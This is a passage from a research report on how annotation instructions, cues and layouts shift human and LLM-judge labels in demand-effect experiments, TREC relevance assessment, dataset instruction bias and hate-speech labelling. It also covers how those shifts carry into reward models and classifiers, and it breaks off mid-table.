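With a strength of 0.2, raters told that the researchers expect low scores still believe, on balance, that high scores are welcome. The method therefore assumes that the added cue is at least as informative as the hints already in the guideline. It also assumes that people generally want to please the requester, so k is positive. If most people did the opposite of what the researchers wanted, the "low" group would give the higher scores.

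A further assumption is that the cue doesn't change how people understand the task. This may be harder to meet in labelling than in a study where participants decide how much money to give away, because people know what giving money means. A rater who hears that the researchers expect low harmfulness scores may conclude that "harmful" covers only severe harm. That rater would then be answering a different question, and the range might not contain the answer to the original one.

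### How far people move

de Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, most of them games about money. The weak cue told participants that the researchers expected them to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. The strong cue said "You will do us a favor" if they did so. These are the average results for four of the tasks, as a percentage of the maximum possible:

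| Task | Weak cue for less | Weak cue for more | Strong cue for less | Strong cue for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving money to another participant | 31.8% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 43.4% |
| Investing in a risky project | 47.2% | 52.4% | 37.3% | 55.0% |
| Pressing buttons for no extra pay | 34.3% | 33.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% |
| Pressing buttons for a cent per 100 points | 46.9% | 48.4% | 44.9% | 49.2% |

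Across all 11 tasks, opposite weak cues moved the averages about 0.13 standard deviations apart, and in most tasks the difference wasn't significant. Opposite strong cues moved them about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and the difference was significant in every task.

If raters split about evenly between two responses, the standard deviation of their labels is 0.5. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations would then be a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the two cue groups, and a shift of 0.6 would be a gap of 30 points. These figures are only a rough guide, since nobody seems to have tried the method on preference labels.

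The researchers also asked participants whether they thought the study was meant to find high or low answers. Weak and strong cues shifted these beliefs by similar amounts, so knowing what the researchers expected was evidently not enough to change most people's answers much. The request for a favour may have given people a reason to act on the belief, or made them more certain of it.

The strong cues affected effort about 3.5 times as much when people earned nothing extra for it. Preference labels could also be easy to sway, because raters usually lose nothing by picking one response over another. But in three other tasks, people making hypothetical choices responded to the cues about as much as people playing for real money. It's therefore unclear whether answers are generally easier to sway when people lose nothing by giving them.

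When 999 participants did a task twice, the second time with a strong cue, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change their answer, and 5% moved the other way. Orne had suspected that subtle cues would be the most powerful, because people who notice an obvious one "lean over backwards to be honest", but few of these participants did so.

Results vary a good deal between studies, though. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* covers 252 effects from 52 studies, which averaged a shift of 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis. A new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate shift away from the hypothesis (−0.46) to a large shift toward it (0.89).

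### Survey participants who didn't help

Mummolo and Peterson looked for demand effects in online surveys and found almost none. They repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants chose between two news items, each labelled with an outlet, such as Fox News or MSNBC. Some read that the researchers expected people to favour outlets friendly to their own party, while others read the opposite prediction. Neither statement significantly changed how strongly people favoured friendly outlets.

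Some participants could also earn a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect under study by 14 percentage points in an experiment about war with democracies and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among participants from Qualtrics, a survey company, or on average across all the experiments that offered it.

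These results can be reconciled with those of de Quidt and colleagues, because Mummolo and Peterson tested whether a cue changed the difference between two experimental conditions, not whether it changed the answers themselves. Suppose raters give a response an average score of 4.0 under one guideline and 4.4 under another. If both guidelines hint that the requester wants high scores, and this adds 0.3 to each average, the averages become 4.3 and 4.7. The difference is still 0.4, so comparing the two guidelines would not reveal that both averages are too high.

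Most of their participants also had more to work out. Someone who reads one version of a news story has to infer which version it is and which answer would support a hypothesis about the two versions. Being told to "give more" requires no such reasoning, and neither does a hint that the requester likes short responses. The news experiment is an exception because its participants could see both options, much as preference raters do. Its results are mildly reassuring about hints that raters have no particular reason to act on.

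Inattention may explain some of the null results. About a third of participants could pick out the hypothesis from a list without being told it, and telling them raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, reports a researcher named Sood's view that demand effects didn't appear because participants weren't paying attention. If so, the results may not apply to raters who have to study a guideline and work under it for weeks.

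Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. De Quidt and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with a representative panel of Americans. About 65% of the panel failed an attention check, compared with 10% of Mechanical Turk workers, yet both groups responded to the cues about equally strongly.

The bonus, which Mummolo and Peterson treat as an unusual case, may be the most relevant one for paid raters. Raters who believe that approval of their work depends on giving the answer the requester wants have a financial reason to give it on every item. However, the bonus promised money for particular answers, whereas most raters can only guess what will get their work approved.

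de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the recent evidence and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally sufficient to deal with it. Their concern is whether demand effects lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Many experiments compare two conditions, where a shift common to both cancels out. A reward model learns from the labels themselves, usually collected under a single guideline, so there may be no second condition to cancel the shift.

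Some shifts in scores cancel out when responses are compared. If raters score responses separately and a hint adds 0.3 to every score, the gap between response A and response B stays the same. A hint that raises scores more for one kind of response, such as short ones, changes the gap between that kind and others, and could teach the reward model to favour that kind.

### People who know they are training an AI

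Raters can also change their answers because of what they themselves want an AI to learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The 213 participants in the main analysis each responded to 24 offers, half from an AI and half from another person.

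A random half of the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. They were more likely than the others to reject unfair offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), but no less likely to accept offers of $4 to $6. Whether the offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen.

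Participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, since the later session paid 15% of winnings. But in a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only other participants would face the AI, which is hard to explain by personal gain alone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the same general result, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes, an intuitive response to social norms and a deliberate attempt at personal gain.

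This probably isn't a demand effect in Orne's sense. In the first experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants what the training would involve, so participants seem to have followed their own ideas about how an AI should behave. But the screens in the training condition also showed a picture of a webcam, which the control group never saw, so feeling watched may explain some of the difference.

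Many preference raters presumably know that their labels will train an AI. A rater who enjoys a sarcastic reply might still pick the polite one, because they don't want a chatbot to be sarcastic with everyone. If they were asked which reply they would prefer to receive, their label instead reflects how they think a chatbot should behave. A developer may well care more about that, but it could then ask raters directly. To find out how much knowing about the training affects labels, it could remind a random half of its raters about it.

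### Pleasing the requester and following its rules

Under the HelpSteer3 guideline described earlier, raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good responses. A rater who does so is giving the requester what it wants, but this isn't a demand effect, because the task is to apply the guideline. A demand effect would occur if the rater inferred that the requester likes brevity in general and chose shorter responses even when they were worse.

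Whether a rater's compliance distorts a label depends on the kind of guideline. A descriptive guideline asks for raters' own views, so any move toward what they think the requester wants makes the label less accurate. Under a prescriptive guideline, compliance distorts the label only when raters guess at wishes the guideline doesn't state. Similarly, de Quidt and colleagues point out that employees offered incentives may work harder partly because they sense that their employer wants them to, and that a researcher interested in the total effect of incentives would want to include this.

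An instruction can explain a task and also reveal what the requester hopes to see. In a 1985 bargaining experiment, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour if they tried to maximise their winnings. Critics objected that this instruction could create a demand effect, and de Quidt and colleagues later based their strong cue on it. In a preference guideline, "we care about safety" could be ambiguous in a similar way. One rater may read it as part of the definition of a good response, and another as a hint that cautious responses should win. A developer that wants raters to put safety first should make that an explicit rule, and one that wants the raters' own views should leave the sentence out.

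The bounding method could also show how much room a rule leaves for guessing. When de Quidt and colleagues had people repeat a task with a cue added, the results were similar to those from separate groups. A developer could therefore repeat a few items at the end of a job, telling a random half of the raters that it expects one answer and the other half that it expects the opposite, and keep these labels out of the training data. If the rule is precise and raters are applying it, the cues should barely change their answers.

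Asking raters afterwards what they thought the requester wanted would be cheaper, but their answers may be unreliable. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants hide how much they have guessed to avoid spoiling their contribution, and researchers avoid pressing them so they don't have to discard the data. Raters who fear that a requester will reject their work have even more reason to say they guessed nothing.

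## Relevance instructions in search evaluation

Search researchers have relied on human ratings since the 1960s, long before anyone collected preference labels for chatbots. An assessor reads a document and decides whether it is relevant to a query. "Relevant" can be as vague as "helpful", and search researchers have had decades to find out how much the instruction affects the ratings and whether it changes their conclusions.

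### What a test collection contains

A test collection has a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Researchers run a search system on the topics and score how high it ranks the relevant documents. They can reuse the judgments to test new systems without hiring assessors again.

The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody can read every document in a large collection, so TREC merges the top documents from many competing systems, for example the first 100 from each, and assessors judge only this pool. The NIST researcher Voorhees explains this method in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*.

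Many search topics include a narrative, a short paragraph defining which documents count as relevant. For example, one topic in UMBC's lecture slides *Test Collections* is about petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands. Under its narrative, any document that discusses such exploration is relevant, but documents about exploration in continental South America are not.

According to NIST's *Data* (2000), TREC also has a general definition of relevance, which begins "If you were writing a report on the subject of the topic". A document is relevant if the assessor would use any information from it in that report, however small a part of the document that information is. If the topic is drilling near the Falklands, a long survey of Argentina's economy with one useful sentence on the drilling is therefore as relevant as a whole study of it.

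### Imagining a different use

TREC defines relevance by asking assessors to imagine a purpose. Cuadra and Katter (1967), in *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*, had already tested whether the imagined purpose affects judgments. They asked 140 judges to rate nine abstracts for relevance to several short statements of what somebody wanted to know. The judges then repeated the ratings, each imagining one of 14 intended uses for the documents.

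The ratings changed markedly with the imagined use, even though the statement of what the person wanted to know stayed the same. This makes sense, because somebody who wants an overview of a field may value an abstract that is useless to somebody looking for one particular result. A judge who was given no purpose therefore presumably had to imagine one.

Every judge first rated the abstracts without an assigned use, so practice or memory could explain some of the change between rounds. Comparing the 14 groups within the second round largely avoids this problem. Cuadra and Katter concluded that relevance judgments might be unreliable and sensitive to conditions that earlier studies had not carefully controlled.

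### How much relevance is enough

Under TREC's rule about small pieces, a document needs only one sentence that pertains to the request to count as relevant, according to *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002). Sormunen's *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (2002) reports a project in which assessors used four grades to reassess documents from the pools for 38 TREC-7 and TREC-8 topics. The grades separated documents with a lot of information on the topic (relevant or highly relevant) from those with little (marginally relevant). About half of the documents the assessors judged relevant at any level were only marginally relevant.

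A stricter instruction could therefore roughly halve the number of documents labeled relevant, even if assessors still agreed about what each document contains. The yes-or-no format also gives marginal and excellent documents the same label.

The reassessment also produced unusually consistent labels. In a 2012 talk, *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber gives a kappa of 0.69 for the project, after reducing the four grades to two, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 for ordinary TREC assessors. Six master's students had reassessed 2,772 documents over six months, with a trial set, corrections and regular meetings. Their better agreement could come from the clearer grades, their contact with one another, or both.

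### A five-page guideline that didn't help

Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, tested whether more detailed instructions alone would raise agreement. They used a task from the TREC Legal Track, which simulates the search for documents that one side in a lawsuit must hand over to the other. A senior lawyer, the "topic authority", decides what is relevant. As under any prescriptive guideline, disagreeing with that decision counts as a mistake.

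The topic covered documents about altering, destroying or retaining evidence. Two final-year high school students judged some documents using only the general topic statement, which is one sentence long. They judged others using a five-page guideline that the topic authority had written after dozens of hours of discussing the topic with the competing teams. It listed types of relevant activity and gave examples of relevant remarks, such as someone mentioning that they had backed up their files. There were about 234 documents per condition, half of them relevant. The kappas from Webber's talk were:

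| Comparison | General statement | Five-page guideline |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 0.519 | 0.528 |
| First student with the official judgments | 0.454 | 0.555 |
| Second student with the official judgments | 0.710 | 0.637 |

None of these changes was significant, and the second student's agreement with the official judgments fell. In a smaller trial on another topic, both students agreed less with the official judgments when they used the detailed guideline, but the differences were not significant.

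The experiment could still have missed a moderate benefit. Webber had calculated that 215 documents per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a kappa difference of 0.23. That implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.16 for the change in agreement between the students. The true interval is probably wider, because some documents came from the same email message. The experiment had only two assessors and one topic, so the result may not apply to other people or guidelines.

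This result looks quite different from that of the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed rules raised agreement sharply. One possible reason is that the students' short instruction already covered much of what to look for. Another is that the long guideline contained terms such as "non-routine" editing of documents, which left assessors to decide what is routine. TREC participants had also appealed the official labels of most of the documents, so these were probably harder than average to judge.

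Webber suggests that people may be unable to fully express their idea of relevance in writing, or to keep so many instructions in mind. There is some evidence that assessors don't apply what they have read. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) cites an analysis by Grossman and Cormack, who attributed most errors in this TREC task to clear failures to follow the guideline. But they studied appealed judgments, and participants appealed only when they thought the error was beyond argument.

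At the end, the students reviewed documents together, which raised their agreement with each other to 0.95 or more. The first student's agreement with the official judgments rose significantly, to about 0.67, but the second student's ended up between the two earlier figures. Webber thinks the first student may simply have adopted the second's view.

### Why search researchers worry less about disagreement

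Search researchers mostly want to know which system is better, and Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that disagreement between assessors hardly affected the answer. A kappa of about 0.5 may therefore be high enough for comparing systems, even if it seems too low for a scientific instrument.

She used topics from TREC-4. The person who wrote each topic had already judged its documents, and two other assessors then judged a sample of them. To measure agreement between two assessors, she divided the number of documents both called relevant by the number at least one called relevant. The original assessor's overlap with the other two was 0.42 and 0.49. The sample contained an unusually large share of relevant documents, which inflated the overlap. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates overlaps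 of 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool.

Voorhees then ranked the search systems using different combinations of the assessors' judgments and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(total number of pairs)

Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four systems receive these scores under a liberal and a strict instruction:

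| System | Liberal instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Four systems make six pairs. Five keep their order and one, B and C, swaps, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Every score has fallen by at least a third, but this doesn't affect tau, which depends only on the systems' order.

NIST's slide *Consistency* gives a mean tau of 0.938 for the TREC-4 experiment. The 33 systems that searched the full collection form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that only about 16 pairs swap order. The result also held for other topics, scoring measures and types of assessor.

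NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons for this stability. Each system's score is an average over many topics, so an odd judgment on one topic has little effect on it. Most topics also have a core of documents that all the assessors judge relevant, and search systems tend to rank these above the marginal ones.

This experiment used different assessors but the same definition of relevance, so its result is about disagreement under one instruction. A new instruction could shift all the assessors' judgments in the same direction. Voorhees came closer to testing this when she combined the judgments, counting a document as relevant either if any assessor accepted it, which resembles a liberal instruction, or only if all of them did, which resembles a strict one. In her slides, she reports that rankings based on these group opinions were also highly correlated with those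 based on a single assessor's.

### When the ranking changes

A stricter instruction can still reverse a ranking if it lowers the scores of one kind of system more than another. Suppose system A usually puts eight relevant documents in its top ten, three of them rich in information, while system B puts six there, five of them rich. A wins 8 to 6 under the liberal criterion and loses 3 to 5 under the strict one. Averaging over more topics doesn't remove the reversal if most topics follow this pattern.

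Assessors' habits can have the same effect. Webber says that stable rankings are unsurprising if differences between assessors are unrelated to differences between systems, but he warns about assessors who just look for keywords. Their judgments would favour systems that match keywords and penalise systems that find relevant documents with different wording.

The direction of assessors' errors also seems to matter. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* summarises a simulation by Carterette and Soboroff in which conservative assessors left the system rankings stable and liberal ones disrupted them. This may be because most of the documents being judged are irrelevant. The original assessors accepted about 8% of the TREC-4 documents, so a pool of 1,000 would contain about 82 relevant ones. An assessor who wrongly rejected 5% of the relevant documents would lose about four, while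 one who wrongly accepted 5% of the irrelevant documents would add about 46.

Assessors have even more freedom with modern collections. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection, which has short web queries, four relevance grades and no narratives. Eight search researchers rejudged documents for its 43 topics, with two researchers per topic.

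For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both new annotators required the distance or travel time for a top grade. But one gave some credit to texts that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other treated most of them as irrelevant. Kappa among the two of them and the original assessor was 0.08 for this query. Across all topics, the new annotators' kappas with the original judgments were only 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades, and 0.28 to 0.31 after merging the grades into two.

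The system rankings were again fairly stable, with an average tau of 0.88 using only the new annotators' judgments and 0.90 with the original ones included. But some systems moved a lot, especially those that used large language models or were trained on their output. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly. Parry and colleagues attribute this mostly to GPT-4o's sensitivity to the order in which it receives documents, so the new judgments may not be the only reason.

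They also worry that developers have tuned their systems to the original assessors' opinions. When they treated their annotators as search systems and scored them against the original judgments, the best result was 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant documents at the top of the first ten. Leading systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher would probably be matching one group's interpretation of the queries rather than finding better documents.

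Parry and colleagues tried supplying the missing narratives for three queries. Annotators judged the same documents under one of two fixed narratives. The researchers report better agreement, but their percentages compare a difficult query with easier ones, so we can't tell how much the narratives helped. They think the query's ambiguity mattered more than which narrative annotators used.

### Prompts for language models that judge relevance

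Many search researchers now use language models as assessors, so they can easily test dozens of instructions on the same documents. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people with experience in search research and 15 language models to write prompts for labeling a passage as relevant or not, grading its relevance from 0 to 3, and choosing the more relevant of two passages. All 30 prompt writers worked from the same description of the tasks. After discarding unusable prompts, Arabzadeh and Clarke had 24 for each task.

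They compared the judges' labels with those of TREC's human assessors. These are the averages for GPT-4o, the strongest of the three judges, with standard deviations across prompts calculated from the published variances:

| Task | Measure | Prompts by language models | Prompts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | Kappa | 0.43 (SD 0.05) | 0.27 (SD 0.31) |
| Grade from 0 to 3 | Kappa | 0.22 (SD 0.03) | 0.22 (SD 0.03) |
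| Choice between two passages | Agreement | 85% (SD about 2 points or less) | 58% (SD 37 points) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that grading was the task most sensitive to the prompt, but the variances for GPT-4o with prompts written by people suggest otherwise. A standard deviation of 37 points around an average of 58% is only possible if some prompts produced less than 30% agreement. The judge had to pick the right passage in both orders to count as agreeing, so random guessing would give 25%. Agreement that low looks more like confusion about the task or the answer format than a different view of relevance.

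UMBRELA, an established prompt, worked well for grading with all three judges. The researchers suspect this is because it splits relevance into narrower questions, such as whether a passage is trustworthy and whether it fits what the searcher wanted. These questions leave the model less room for interpretation, much as detailed rules do for people.

The 24 prompts for each task differed in many ways at once. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept the grade definitions identical and changed only the tone of the surrounding text, in five steps from rude to extremely deferential. They wrote three versions of each tone and tested eight judges on up to 3,498 query-passage pairs.

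The tone of the prompt made little difference for most judges. The clearest exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose kappa with the human labels rose from 0.43 to about 0.48 under both the rudest and the most deferential prompts. With a neutral prompt, its ratings averaged 0.54 points above the human assessors' on the 0-to-3 scale, and both extremes of tone made it stricter.

Zhang and Li describe this as a change in strictness that need not involve better judgment. They measure it with:

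A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

Δ is the judge's average score under a neutral prompt minus the humans' average, and D is how much the new tone changes the judge's average. If A is negative, the tone has brought the judge closer to the humans' strictness, and agreement should rise. For a judge with Δ = 0.5, a tone that lowers scores by 0.2 gives A = −0.2. For a judge with Δ = −0.1, the same tone gives A = +0.2, so agreement should fall. Across seven judges and four tones, A and the change in kappa had a correlation of −0.68, even though the researchers calculated the two from different queries.

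The order of the passages changed, but less than the scores did. Tau between the passage rankings and those from the neutral prompt ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.74 means that about one pair of passages in eight is reversed. nDCG@10 never changed by more than 0.011 on average.

The prompts varied in more than tone. One of the rude prompts also told the judge, "Don't waste my time with explanations." Small changes in wording could also affect agreement. One very deferential prompt lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, while two others with nearly the same politeness score didn't lower it.

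Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore compared reworded prompts with exact repeats. For ten of their judges, relevance labels matched 84% to 97% of the time across rewordings and 90% to nearly 100% across repeats. Rewording usually made the labels less consistent, but some of the inconsistency would have occurred without it.

A human assessor's instructions can also include a model's judgment. In the data for NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, some assessors learned that UMBRELA had rated a document "Related" or "Highly Relevant" before they judged it. This may save assessors time, but it could bias them toward the model's rating. NIST records which condition applied to each judgment, so researchers can at least analyse the conditions separately.

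### Stable rankings and unstable training labels

Comparing search systems requires only ranking a few dozen average scores, and changes to individual labels can largely cancel out. In preference training, a reward model learns from the labels themselves, so it can learn any consistent change the instruction causes.

Suppose a developer turns relevance judgments into training pairs by preferring every relevant document to every irrelevant one. One query has two highly relevant documents, two marginally relevant ones and six irrelevant ones. Under a liberal instruction, the highly and marginally relevant documents all count as relevant, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Under a strict instruction, only the two highly relevant documents count, which gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, 12 of which are also among the 24.

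The liberal and strict sets of preference pairs never contradict each other, and both could produce the same ranking of a group of search systems. But the liberal set has no pairs in which a rich document is preferred to a marginal one, so a model trained on it gets no direct signal to favor a full answer over a passing mention. The strict set includes such pairs but has none in which a marginal document is preferred to an irrelevant one.

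Zhang and Li accordingly consider tone a bigger problem when a language model's labels are used as training targets than when researchers use them to compare rankings. They recommend calibrating the tone and varying the wording wherever the absolute labels matter. Varying the wording would help with quirks of phrasing, but if every version sets the same low threshold for relevance, a model trained on the labels will still learn that threshold.

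## How instruction effects carry over into datasets and models

A guideline can affect a trained model only through the data that people or AI judges produce under it. Annotators may imitate the guideline's examples when they write text, and its wording may change how readily they apply a label when they label text. Developers may merge answers to different questions, which can teach a reward model a score gap that matches none of them. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the guideline serves as its prompt.

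### Copied examples

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues examined 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. For most of these datasets, crowdworkers read a guideline with a few examples and then wrote questions, rather than rating responses.

One of the datasets, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time. Its guideline for questions about duration gave three examples, including "how long did Jack play basketball?", and all three used "how long". The same phrase appeared in 87.6% of the duration questions in the test set, although workers could have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration of".

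For each dataset, the researchers read the guideline's examples, picked out the most common short word pattern and searched the collected items for it. On average, 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the items followed the pattern. The researchers call this "instruction bias".

Some of this overlap would have occurred without copying, because several of the patterns are broad. In MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did". Only one of the seven examples in the guideline fits this pattern, yet about 40% of the workers' questions do. The workers probably wrote "what is" because people often start questions that way. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own guideline.

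A small experiment gives a better idea of how much the examples matter. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, with and without examples in the instructions:

| Task | Pattern | Share without examples | Share with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| Whom or what a word refers to | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

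The examples also reduced the number of distinct patterns, from 10 to 4 on the first task and from 9 to 5 on the second. But "how long" was popular even without examples, so the examples account for 30 of the 68 percentage points in its share. The experiment had only ten participants, and the paper doesn't say whether the same students wrote both sets of questions or in what order.

Adding more examples may not help. In five of the 14 datasets, workers used the pattern more often than the guideline did, and most of those guidelines had more examples than average. The researchers suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples, so that no single pattern dominates.

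### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar phrasing

Parmar and colleagues then trained T5 and BART, two language models from around 2019, in a smaller and a larger version. They trained each one either on all of a dataset's items or only on those that followed the pattern, and tested it on items with and without the pattern. The scores run from 0 to 100. These are averages over the six datasets on which they trained all four models:

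| Model | Trained on pattern items, tested with pattern | Trained on pattern items, tested without | Trained on all items, tested with pattern | Trained on all items, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 52.6 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| BART-base | 46.6 | 33.6 | 46.9 | 42.0 |
| BART-large | 49.2 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 42.1 |

The gaps alone are weak evidence, since the items without the pattern might be harder. Stronger evidence is that adding such items to the training data raised scores on test items without the pattern by 3 to 8 points but hardly raised scores on the rest. A larger training set would normally have raised both.

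The effect was much bigger on a seventh dataset, DROP. Its questions require simple arithmetic about a passage, and their dominant pattern is "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "points". A specialised model trained only on questions with that pattern scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on the others. When trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, respectively. Many of the other questions presumably need a different kind of answer, such as a name, which was rare in the first model's training data.

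The researchers conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the pattern. They report that after training on pattern items, T5-base's score fell by 24.5% on unfamiliar phrasing, compared with 8.3% for T5-large. But only the first figure includes the DROP dataset. On the same six datasets, the drops are about 16% and 8%. When the training data included all the items, the larger BART model had no advantage.

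They also warn that a test set full of copied patterns makes a model look better than it is. T5-base, trained on all items, scores about 51 if 60% of test questions follow the pattern. If only 20% of real users' questions do, it would score about 49 on those, a modest difference.

It is unclear how much of this applies to preference data. A rater who only picks response A or B has no opening words to copy. But Anthropic's and Meta's workers also wrote the requests that the chatbots answered. If every sample request in a guideline asked for a recipe or a travel plan, workers might write more requests like these, and the reward model would be trained on little else. Today's language models are trained on far more varied text than T5 and BART were, so unfamiliar phrasing should affect them less. A missing type of request could still matter, because the reward model would have to predict which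 responses people prefer without training examples of that type.

### Five layouts and two labels

Annotators who only assign labels can still change a dataset by using one label more often. In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order made less difference for offensive language, which they found in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

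Kern and colleagues followed such effects into trained models. In their experiment with 917 annotators, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets under each of the five layouts. Everybody had the same definitions and examples, and only the order and arrangement of the questions changed:

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
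| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Each layout had about 180 annotators and 9,000 labels, as in the earlier design effect example. If the intraclass correlation was also 0.05, the standard error of a difference between two layouts is about 1.3 or 1.4 points. The largest differences, 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech, are about five times that, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

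The smaller differences are less certain. The researchers report a highly significant difference in hate speech labels between the two layouts with two screens per tweet (t = 5.93), but this is hard to reconcile with a gap of only 1.4 points. Even if all 9,000 labels were independent, that gap would be about twice its standard error.

The one-screen layout produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Annotators could tick either or both, and some may have stopped after ticking one. Seeing the options together may also have led annotators to exaggerate the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers say they should have included a version with the options in reverse order. In the layouts with two full passes through the tweets, each label was less common when it came on the second pass, perhaps because annotators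 had grown tired or bored.

### What the models learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues trained separate BERT models on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. BERT is a small language model from 2018 that researchers often use to classify text. They trained each version ten times and averaged its balanced accuracy. For offensive language, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of offensive tweets and the share of inoffensive tweets that a model labels correctly.

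On labels from all five layouts together, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on labels from the one-screen layout performed worst on offensive language. The models' predictions for individual tweets also differed. Krippendorff's alpha between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech.

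Even so, models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The models may still have learned the effects of the layout. Suppose annotators under two layouts would rank all the tweets in the same order, from most to least hateful, but one group labels the top 27% as hate speech and the other the top 34%. Models trained on the two sets could learn the same ranking and differ only in their cutoff for hate speech. Neither would then have an advantage on its own group's labels under a measure that depends only on ranking, such as the ROC-AUC that the researchers also used. But a platform that deleted every tweet its model flagged would delete more with the second model.

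A more direct check would compare the share of tweets each model flags with the share flagged in its training labels. The paper reports how much the models' predictions agree, but not the share of tweets each model flags. It also has no second group of annotators using the same layout. Models trained on labels from two such groups would also disagree somewhat, because different people supplied the labels. Comparing that disagreement with the disagreement between models trained on different layouts would show how much of the variation comes from the layout.

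The layout used to collect the test labels also affected the models' scores. Models scored worse at detecting offensive language, and better at detecting hate speech, when the test labels came from the one-screen layout. A developer who collects all the test labels with one layout may therefore mistake an effect of the layout for a strength or weakness of the model. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels under several layouts, especially for testing.

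Reward models learn from comparisons, so a layout would change their scores only if it affected some kinds of response more than others. (The next section covers models trained on labels from factual and normative questions.)

### Merging answers to different questions

A reward model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset even if every rater answers accurately. In the earlier example about a blocked drain, 85% of raters chose the acid (A) over the plunger (B) when asked for the more helpful response, and 14% did when asked for the safer one. A developer who puts both sets of labels into one file without recording the question can no longer tell the helpfulness labels from the safety labels.

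The loss described earlier is lowest when the probability that the reward model gives to A equals A's share of the merged labels, p. If w is the fraction of labels that come from the helpfulness question, then p = 0.8455w + 0.1359(1 − w), where 0.8455 and 0.1359 are the 85% and 14% before rounding. The score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)):

| Share of helpfulness labels | A's share of all labels | Score gap, A minus B |
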